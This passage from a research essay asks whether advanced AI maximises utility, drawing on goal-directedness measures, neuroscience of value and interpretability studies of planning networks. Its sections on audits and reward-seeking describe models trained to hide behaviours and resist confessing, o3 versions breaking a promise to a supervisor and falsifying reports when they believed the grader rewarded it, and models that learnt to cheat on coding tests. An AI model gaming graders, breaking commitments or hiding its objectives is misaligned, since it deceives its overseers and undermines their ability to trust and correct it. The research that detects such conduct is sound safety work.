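| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent could have only one goal, the odds favoured the device explanation by about a trillion to one. When they allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the odds favoured the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one. A system with changing goals can therefore look like a device that only reacts to its inputs if the observer assumes that goals are fixed.

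The same calculation suggests a fair way to treat changing values. An explanation that allows values to change spreads its predictions over more possible paths, so each change makes the observed path somewhat less probable. Defenders of the thesis can appeal to changing values if they accept this reduction in probability, but an AI whose values supposedly changed before every choice would be evidence against the thesis.

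MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It asks how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random:

score = average log-probability of its actions under the best goal-pursuing model − average log-probability under random choice.

The goal-pursuing models cover every level of competence, and each is as random as its level of success allows. Suppose a mouse can run left or right and runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model that best predicts the mouse gives an 80% chance of running towards the cheese, so the average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A model that assumes random choice averages ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always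 runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that runs at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues say the score could be made negative here, but they leave it unsigned for simplicity. They also warn that the result depends on which goals we consider. Any system that never acts randomly, such as Shah's twitching robot, gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would not be very informative.

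Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and we can always describe its goal in finer detail. On their view, a score shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system. They see a similar difficulty in looking for goals inside a network, because someone has to decide what an internal state means. These are good reasons to distrust a single score. Still, we could test whether the mouse wants cheese in particular by replacing it with bread, and we could keep running such tests until the remaining ambiguity no longer matters.

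Both measures score behaviour, which is their main weakness as evidence for the thesis. Orseau and colleagues point out that AlphaGo's policy network plays Go at a high level without any search. It is still natural to describe the network as wanting to win, because that is much simpler than listing its weights. A lookup table that always sent the mouse to the cheese would also score 0.69. A high score is evidence that a system is an as-if maximiser, but it does not show how the system chooses.

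Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal representations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key first. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. The model seems to have a habit of going for keys.

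They also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity and found that its moves broadly fitted that map. This helps separate planners from rewards, because a wrong turn on the real grid may be a sensible move on the model's inaccurate map. In that case, the wrong turn reflects a false belief rather than a strange goal.

### Looking for secrets that researchers have planted

An audit for hidden objectives tests whether investigators can find a motive that somebody has deliberately trained into a model. Because the trainers know the motive, they can check whether the method works. An influential 2025 audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. The model may reveal something there that it has learnt to conceal when it speaks as the assistant.

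*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built on that work with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

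With ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. Internal tools, which read or altered the target's internal activity, helped with some models but never matched the best external tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learnt their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learnt from examples of the behaviour. One internal tool, which pushed the target's activity towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%.

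Failing to find a hidden value is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a hidden value, and that an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls only from 50% to about 30% (0.42 ÷ 1.42). The real figure could be higher, since a value that arose naturally might be harder to find than a planted one.

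Success in these audits also provides little evidence about whether models maximise utility. If a model flatters people because of a single drive, an investigator could identify that drive without learning whether the model weighs flattery against anything else.

### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can also change what a model believes about the results of its actions and see whether its choices change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues used this method in the o3 experiment mentioned earlier, from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They tested whether a model was trying to do what its users and developers intended or to get a high score from its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. Both motives normally lead to the same behaviour, because the grader rewards what the developers want.

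The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learnt that graders prefer code written in style A and users prefer style B. The other copy learnt the reverse. If the first copy uses style A more often than the second does, the model follows graders' preferences, and if it uses style A less often, the model follows users' preferences.

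The procedure was this elaborate for two reasons. A model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may treat the situation as a test and act accordingly. And when the documents described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learnt that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership approved of the law, and adopted the style.

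The researchers checked the method by training three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target every time on short programming tasks. In three other kinds of task, it still worked for the models trained to please graders and leadership, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured graders.

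The four versions of o3 came from a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, their tendency to side with the grader grew. Their choices between other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

The clearest numbers come from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

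| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, about falsifying reports, gave similar results. The method also identified models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learnt to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

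This is much better evidence about thinking than a goal-directedness score, because the researchers changed what the model believed and its choice changed too. The test has the same logic as making an animal's food worthless. The late version of o3 nearly always kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, whereas a fixed habit of breaking promises would have continued despite the new belief.

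The evidence comes from only one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. When the method finds nothing, the model may simply not have learned the documents' content. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. They treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one kind of task and not in another, so the late version of o3 might be driven to please graders only in some contexts.

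A modified experiment could test whether a model weighs the grader's points against leadership's objections on a common scale. Researchers could teach different copies of the model that the grader gives 1, 10 or 100 points for finishing the job, and that leadership minds a broken promise slightly or very much. A model that weighed the two would need more points to break the promise when leadership minded more, whereas one with a simple drive to please the grader would break it for any number of points.

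### Results that would count against the thesis

Developers can run many copies of one model from the same starting point, with its weights frozen, so that its values have no time to drift between tests. Someone defending the claim that the model maximises utility then can't explain inconsistent choices by saying its values changed between tests. If developers also fix in advance what the utility function may depend on, the defender can't add new factors afterwards to fit the choices.

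Suppose some copies of a model are managing an unfamiliar project and will pay up to $50 to avoid an hour's delay. Others will accept up to four hours' delay to save a file. If the model values everything on one scale, and these amounts are small enough for its exchange rates to stay steady, it should pay up to about $200 to save the same file. If further copies refuse to pay more than $20, the choices don't fit a single scale with steady exchange rates. One mismatch could be a slip or a misunderstanding. But large mismatches would be serious evidence against the thesis if they turned up in many new and important tasks, continued when the model had plenty of time to think, and didn't stop it from planning well.

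It would also count against the hypothesis if the model handled such tasks well but made the same choices even when it knew their results had become better or worse for it. The model would then be acting from something more like habit. Gaps in the model's preferences, like the one between the egg and the album, would be a third kind of contrary evidence.

The thesis is about AI more advanced than today's, so one inconsistent model is only weak evidence against it, and a trend across models would be more informative. If models got better at unfamiliar problems while their exchange rates became no more consistent, it would be hard to argue that solving such problems requires a common scale. The thesis would gain real support if exchange rates measured in some tasks predicted choices in others more and more accurately, and did so better than a model of separate drives with as many adjustable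 numbers, even if nobody could yet find the scale in the weights.

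## Do human and animal brains compute utilities?

Both sides of the debate cite brains, because they are the best-studied example of general intelligence with messy machinery and changing values. If people and monkeys compare very different goods by scoring them on one internal scale, evolution and learning have produced such a scale at least once. If they choose well without one, advanced AI might too. Neuroscientists disagree about which is true. Most of their evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes.

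### Monkeys choosing between juices

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single neurons in this region while monkeys chose between two juices offered in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey takes one drop of apple juice over two drops of grape, takes four drops of grape over one of apple, and is indifferent when there are three. A drop of apple juice is then worth three drops of grape to it. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe the three kinds of neuron that the experiment revealed:

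- *Offer value* cells tracked the value of one of the two juices on offer.
- *Chosen value* cells tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. In our example, such a cell would respond equally to one drop of apple and three of grape.
- *Taste* cells tracked which juice the monkey chose, regardless of the amount.

The value cells responded the same way wherever the juice appeared on the screen and whichever way the monkey had to look to choose it. A later study found that a cell tracking one juice also responded the same way whatever the alternative was. We would expect this from an animal with transitive preferences. If values explain its choices, it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A only if the value of at least one good depends on the alternative.

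Other experiments added probability, delay and effort. Male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and neurons tracked the combined value of the juice and the picture. In people, brain scans showed activity that rose with subjective value when volunteers traded money against food, delay or risk, and even when they made hypothetical decisions about saving lives. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) describes a study in which activity in part of this area tracked people's exchange rate between money and looking at attractive faces. But a scan pools the activity of many neurons, so it can't show that the same neurons encode the value of both money and faces.

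The neurons also adjust to the range of values on offer. Suppose a cell can add up to 20 spikes a second to its normal firing. If offers are worth between 0 and 4 units, an offer worth 4 produces all 20 extra spikes. If they are worth between 0 and 10, the same offer produces only 8. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think this explains an older finding that neurons responded strongly to a juice paired with a worse one and weakly to the same juice paired with a better one. Within each range, the cell's firing rate still shows how much better one offer is than another, which a ranking would not. But to compare offers across sessions, the brain would also need a record of each session's range.

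### Turning a value up

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) passed a small electric current through monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex to test whether the values encoded there cause the monkeys' choices (*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*). In one experiment, two juices were offered one after the other, and the current affected only the value of the offer on the screen at the time.

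Another experiment used the fact that neurons adjust their firing to the range of values on offer. Suppose apple juice offers run from 0 to 4 units of value and grape juice offers from 0 to 10. If an extra spike per second represents 0.2 units of apple but 0.5 units of grape, a current that adds two spikes a second to both sets of cells should raise the value of apple by 0.4 and of grape by 1. As predicted, the current shifted the monkeys' choices towards the juice with the wider range. A general effect on attention or movement would probably not depend on the range of values in this way.

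Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) used much weaker currents in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two, made its choices more erratic but left its average exchange rate between the juices about the same. Stimulation during the first offer did not have this effect. They concluded that the region helps to compare values as well as to represent them. The experiment used only two monkeys, choosing between two juices at a time.

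Results from rodents are less consistent. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports that switching off part of the orbitofrontal cortex severely disrupted choices between juices. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that rats chose as before when researchers switched off another part. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) reports that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and a deeper region, the dorsomedial striatum, to make economic choices, and lists several other areas that represent value. If the brain holds values in several places, those values might differ.

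Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. They report an emerging view that the region represents the structure of a task or environment, which helps an animal predict outcomes, including their value. On that view, the region is more like a world model than an evaluator.

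### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that the brain can calculate values when it has to, but doubt that it normally chooses this way. By "value" they mean a single number on a scale that covers every kind of good. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need such a number, because they will want the orange if they are thirsty and the car if they have a journey to make.

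Hayden and Niv's main objection to the recordings is that researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with the inferred value. A better offer also attracts more attention and makes the animal more alert. They compare the brain to a swarm of bees choosing a new home. A scout checks only three or four of about 20 features of a site before advertising it to the others. The swarm chooses mostly through competition among sites for followers, in which popular sites attract more. Recordings of the scouts' signals would correlate with the quality of the sites, even though no bee had calculated any site's value.

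Hayden and Niv suggest, as an alternative, that brains learn directly what to do. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation, and the actor learns which action to take. Suppose four buttons give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that presses at random gets 2.25 drops on average, so the critic learns to predict that amount. A press that gives 3 drops exceeds the prediction by 0.75, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat it, while a press that gives 1 drop falls short by 1.25, so the actor becomes less likely to repeat it. Eventually the actor may always press the third button, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four buttons. These strengths no longer show that the fourth button is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

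Once trained, the actor is an amortised policy. But as Hayden and Niv recognise, the critic still had to measure reward on some scale during training, so their alternative needs a common scale for learning, though not for making choices.

Some behaviour fits this account. Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options won money more often, and which of two others lost money less often. Suppose the worse option in the first pair wins £1 a quarter of the time and the better option in the second pair loses £1 a quarter of the time. They are worth 25p and −25p on average, yet people asked to choose between options like these tended to pick the one that loses money. It had been the right choice in its own pair, whereas the other option had been the wrong choice in its pair. A brain that stored each option's value relative to its partner could make the same mistake, so the result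 is clearer evidence against a common scale than against values of any kind.

Hayden and Niv propose a test that would be harder to explain away. If neurons represent value, their response to two new offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should match their response to a single offer of 0.10 ml. *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a page on the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's website, describes a similar experiment. Monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards. Single neurons responded similarly to bundles the monkeys liked equally, even when the amounts of juice differed, and more strongly to a preferred bundle, even if it contained less of one component. This is good evidence that single cells combine two goods into one quantity, but it doesn't show that the quantity covers everything a monkey wants.

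### Choosing by comparison

*Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011) reviews theories in which people only compare things. A pan balance shows which of two objects is heavier without giving the weight of either, and the brain might similarly judge which of two options is better without calculating the value of either.

One such theory, *decision by sampling*, says that people judge an amount by comparing it with others they remember. Suppose you remember prices of £2, £5, £8, £20, £60 and £300. Raising a prize from £1 to £10 takes it past three of them, while raising it from £301 to £310 takes it past none. The same £9 therefore matters more when the prize is small, as it would if you had a utility function that flattened out, even though you only counted comparisons.

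Researchers asked people what a 50% chance of winning £200 was worth. When the possible answers were £40, £50, £60 and £70, the most popular was £60. When the possible answers were £90, £100, £110 and £120, the most popular was £100. If most people had consistently valued the gamble at about £60, they should have picked £90, the lowest answer on the second list. If they had consistently valued it at about £100, they should have picked £70, the highest answer on the first. In another experiment, people offered more money to avoid a given electric shock when recent shocks had been milder.

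These effects show that people's valuations shift with context, but perhaps not that people have no valuations. Someone unsure what a gamble is worth might reasonably take the list of answers as a hint. But someone who only compares things will look consistent if the same comparisons keep coming up, so consistent choices in familiar surroundings don't show that a person has a scale of value. Vlaev and colleagues also cite a review that found both absolute and relative values in the brain, in different circuits.

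### Mixing planning with habit

If brains represent values, they might get them from past rewards or from thinking ahead. Experiments that make food worthless to rats can separate these two sources. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way to measure both at once in people. Its 17 volunteers each played about 200 rounds of what psychologists now call the two-step task.

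In each round, the player first chooses between two symbols. One leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other has the opposite odds. The player then chooses between two more symbols on that screen, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

Suppose you choose the symbol that usually leads to pink, land on blue instead, and win. A habit learner strengthens whatever came before the win, so it picks the same symbol again. A planner sees that blue has become more attractive and switches to the symbol that usually leads there. If you now expect to win 80% of the time on blue and 40% on pink, the planner's values are:

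- pink symbol: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52
- blue symbol: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

The volunteers used both habit and planning. They tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, but how strongly depended on whether the win had come by the usual route. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that adds the two kinds of value, and the median player gave 61% of the weight to habit and 39% to planning. If habit valued the pink symbol at 0.7 and the blue one at 0.5, and planning valued them at 0.52 and 0.68, this player would value pink at 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.52 ≈ 0.63 and blue at 0.61 × 0.5 + 0.39 × 0.68 ≈ 0.57, and would lean towards pink. The balance between habit and planning varied a lot from person to person.

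Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum reflected forecasts from both habit learning and planning, in proportions similar to those in people's choices. This was surprising because scientists had linked that activity to habit learning, so they would have expected it to reflect only the habit forecasts. The result suggests that the brain combines the two kinds of forecast instead of running two separate systems. However, the analysis treated each player's balance between planning and habit as constant, and someone who alternated between the two could produce similar averages. The prizes were also all money, so the task can't show whether people weigh different goods on one scale.

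### Allais's choices: structure or error?

If people had a common scale and used it as expected-utility theory requires, they wouldn't make the choices that Allais described. The standard version of his puzzle is easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
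| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

People typically prefer A to B, but D to C. Tickets 12 to 100 give the same result under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so an expected-utility maximiser who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

Random slips don't explain the pattern. Suppose 60 people out of 100 really prefer A and C, the other 40 really prefer B and D, and everyone picks the wrong option 20% of the time. The expected number choosing A is then 48 + 8 = 56, and the same number would choose C, so the majority would not switch sides between the two questions. The usual pattern must come from something systematic in how people choose.

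One candidate is the *priority heuristic*, which Hayden and Niv cite as a way of choosing without values. Someone using it compares the worst results first. A guarantees $1 million and B might give nothing, so they pick A. C and D have the same worst result, and its probabilities, 89% for C and 90% for D, are too close to matter. They then compare the best results and pick D.

But a chooser with a common scale could make the same choices if it distorted probabilities. Let $1 million be worth 1 and $5 million be worth 1.5. Suppose the chooser treats a 99% chance of winning something as 94%, because winning no longer feels certain, but doesn't distort chances of 10% and 11%. B is then worth 0.94 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.99, which is less than A's 1. D is worth 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15, which is more than C's 0.11. Allais's choices therefore show that people don't weight utilities by probability in the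 standard way, but they don't show whether people have a common scale.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choices alone can't show whether people are making a mistake. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers* used monkeys' neural firing as a separate measure of what the monkeys wanted. When juices were offered one after the other, the monkeys' choices were biased, and the biases reduced the value they got, as measured by that firing. Hayden and Niv would object that this assumes the neurons represent value.

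### From brains to AI

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects future AI to use the same learning methods as the brain, which he describes as actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. He thinks the safety problems will resemble those of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a model it has learnt, more than those of language models. According to Byrnes, a language model writes something clever almost entirely because a person would have written it in similar circumstances. A brain-like AI, he says, will do something clever because it is following a plan that its rewards have made it want to follow.

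If Byrnes is right about the design, such an AI would have a planner and an evaluator, and would come close to thinking by maximising utility. But a system can be called "actor-critic" without thinking this way, since Hayden and Niv use the label for one that chooses without using option values. It depends on whether the critic judges plans at the moment of choice or only trains the actor beforehand. Results from the two-step task suggest that human brains evaluate some options by looking ahead, though the experiments on context cast doubt on whether the brain's evaluations fit one lasting scale.

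Byrnes's inference also depends on a change in how developers build AI. He accepts that language models could rely less on imitation if developers trained them with much more reinforcement learning. The models might then acquire some of the motives he expects in brain-like AI, but we couldn't assume that they worked internally like a brain.

Others, including nostalgebraist and the shard theorists, conclude instead that intelligence doesn't require a single utility function. The human example is a strong argument against the claim that a mind must be a perfect maximiser to be dangerous or useful. It is a weaker argument against the claim that minds become more like maximisers as they become more capable, because human brains represent only one level of capability.

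It also matters why brains take shortcuts. Hayden and Niv suggest that they do so because valuing things is difficult. An insurance company pricing thousands of risks uses computers to express possible losses in money and multiply them by their probabilities, rather than relying on its employees' feelings about each risk. An AI that can calculate easily might do the same for many more of its decisions. But if people rely on context because it usually tells them something useful, an AI might keep doing so however much computing power it had.

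## What has been found inside trained networks?

Researchers have looked for plans, goals and values inside trained networks. To do so, they can read every number in a network, change any of them and rerun the same decision, whereas neuroscientists can record from only a small fraction of a brain's neurons.

Some systems would plan regardless of what their networks had learnt, because their designers wrote a search procedure into them. Like AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's later game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero combine learnt networks with such a procedure. Both predict results, score them on one scale (roughly, the chance of winning) and choose by the score. This design works, but its success isn't evidence that training tends to produce it, because the designers put it there. To find out whether advanced AI would come to think this way without such a design, we have to look at networks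 whose designers didn't add a search procedure.

### A goal that researchers could move

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) describe what they believe was the first goal located inside a trained policy network. The network steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

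They looked at about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the two. Using three distances, they predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which mattered even after they accounted for walking distance. A planner would have little reason to care about straight-line distance, since cheese behind a wall can be two squares away but take 30 steps to reach. It looks more as if nearby cheese triggers a drive to get it.

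About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the maze, and 11 of them track where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the mouse towards the matching spot. But moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track it.

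This is good evidence that an internal goal can cause behaviour, but it doesn't establish any of the five conditions for utility-maximising thought. The channels mark a target, and nobody found predicted results or scores for competing routes. The network looks most like a collection of drives that depend on context, as shard theorists would expect. Turner, one of the researchers, is a shard theorist. The network is also small, and its task requires little planning.

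### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that works like AlphaZero. For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed its search and studied the policy network, which picks a move after processing the position once. Even without search, Leela is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't.

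In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If a network evaluated moves only from the current position, its choice would probably not depend especially on h4. To test whether Leela's did, the researchers changed the board slightly so that the best move was different. They then used activation patching, which meant copying the network's activity for a single square from the changed board into its processing of the original one.

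Across the puzzles, patching the square where the third move would land was unusually damaging. In one layer, the average effect was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's square and the changed square, the next most damaging square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. A simple decoder identified the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

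Cruz (2025) later reported in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead, as well as alternative lines, though this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets" and finds that learned preferences for certain moves can override its look-ahead. Habit similarly overrode what the heavily trained mice knew about the lever.

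These studies are evidence that the system meets the condition of predicting the results of several options. They don't show how Leela compares those options, because the researchers found future moves in the network but not scores for them. Leela is also an imperfect example of planning that arises on its own, because the policy network in systems of this kind learns to imitate the choices of a built-in search, which is already a planner.

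### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC to play Sokoban, with no built-in search or model of the game. The network solved more levels when it had extra time to process the board before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

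In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan inside the network that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter standard, counting an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. For each square, they decoded which way the agent expected to push a box off it, if at all. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent built the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced some that turned out to be blocked.

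To test whether the plans caused the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. It normally chose the short one. They edited its internal plan to favour the long one, and compared this with random edits of similar size:

| Layer edited | Agent took long route | After random edit | Box took long route | After random edit |
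|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold planned paths. When the researchers erased what these 59 had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 11%, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41%.

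The network starts with short pieces of path next to boxes and targets, and its weights extend each piece a square or so at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths for a box conflict, each suppresses the other until the one with the higher numbers wins. The researchers compare these numbers to a value function and call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning.

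More surprisingly, the agent prefers short paths even though the numbers its network uses to choose a path don't reflect length. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1 in training, so a route of 6 steps earns 0.4 more than one of 10. But the agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects box and target sooner. The researchers used this discovery to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Anyone who watched only the agent's normal choices would include a penalty per step in its utility function, but the network's path numbers contain no such penalty.

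The Sokoban network is the strongest evidence so far that training can produce a planner even when no search is built in. It predicts results and chooses by something like a score, which stays on roughly one scale within a level. But Sokoban involves no chance, so the network has nothing to weight by probability, and it plays only that game. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a similar agent trained on a version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

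### Planning a rhyme

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often plans the rhyme in a couplet before writing the second line, even though language models predict text one piece at a time. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it began the second line, parts of the network that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and it ended that line with "rabbit".

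When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They also inserted a new planned word, "rabbit" or "green", into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. The planned word affected the middle of the line as well as the end. But they found planned words in only about half the poems they studied, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

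Researchers have since looked for the same ability in open models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that altering rhyme information in the larger Qwen-3 models tested changes the rhyme they produce. But when researchers gave the models the altered middle of the line and let them finish it, the models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. The models seem to choose a rhyme early but do little to prepare for it.

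Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, decoded the upcoming rhyme from activity at the line break in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. When they patched that activity to test whether it mattered, only Gemma-3-27B depended on it. The other models apparently kept drawing on the earlier word they had to rhyme with, which requires no plan. Steering could still work in Qwen, so these findings may be compatible with its success there, because a model can respond to a strong artificial signal at a position where it normally makes little use of the natural one.

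The experiment on Claude supports the condition about prediction in a limited sense, since the model represents possible endings for a line and writes towards one. But a rhyme is a feature of the model's own text, not a consequence in the world. None of these studies found a score that the model used to choose "rabbit" over "habit".

### Forecasts of success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small decoder to predict from a language model's activity whether it would answer a maths problem correctly. The decoder needed less than 1% of the numbers in a layer, even when predicting before the model had started writing. Xu and colleagues call these numbers "value neurons". They also found numbers that rise when the reasoning goes unexpectedly well and fall when it goes wrong, much as dopamine neurons do in the brain.

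Researchers set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter model. Averaged over four layers, this cut the model's score on a maths test from 75.2% to 20.3%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. Removing the value neurons hardly affected scores on two tests of factual recall, though the researchers checked this in only one layer. The most important value neurons for maths questions overlapped with those for science questions, which suggests that the model uses the same forecast in more than one subject.

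Xu and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence, because some of these neurons may have unusually large activations, and zeroing them could disrupt any difficult calculation. A more direct test would be to raise the forecast for one line of reasoning and see whether the model then follows it. The forecast is also different from a preference, since a model could give a trivial sum and a cure for cancer the same 80% chance of success without representing that one matters more. The study therefore supports the claim that the model predicts its success, and hints that a planner could use such predictions to weight outcomes by probability, but it offers little evidence of a common scale of value.

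Several recent studies suggest that a quantity decodable from a network's activity need not cause its behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested whether a language model gambles differently after unrealised gains and losses than after realised ones. A direction in the model's activity tracked this difference, and bets were about 84 Swiss francs larger for each standard deviation increase in the signal. After the researchers controlled for other features of the prompts, the figure fell to about 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. In matched pairs of prompts, the signal didn't predict the bets at all. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes a similar gap in language-model agents between the values they represent and the policies they follow.

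### One evaluator for many tasks?

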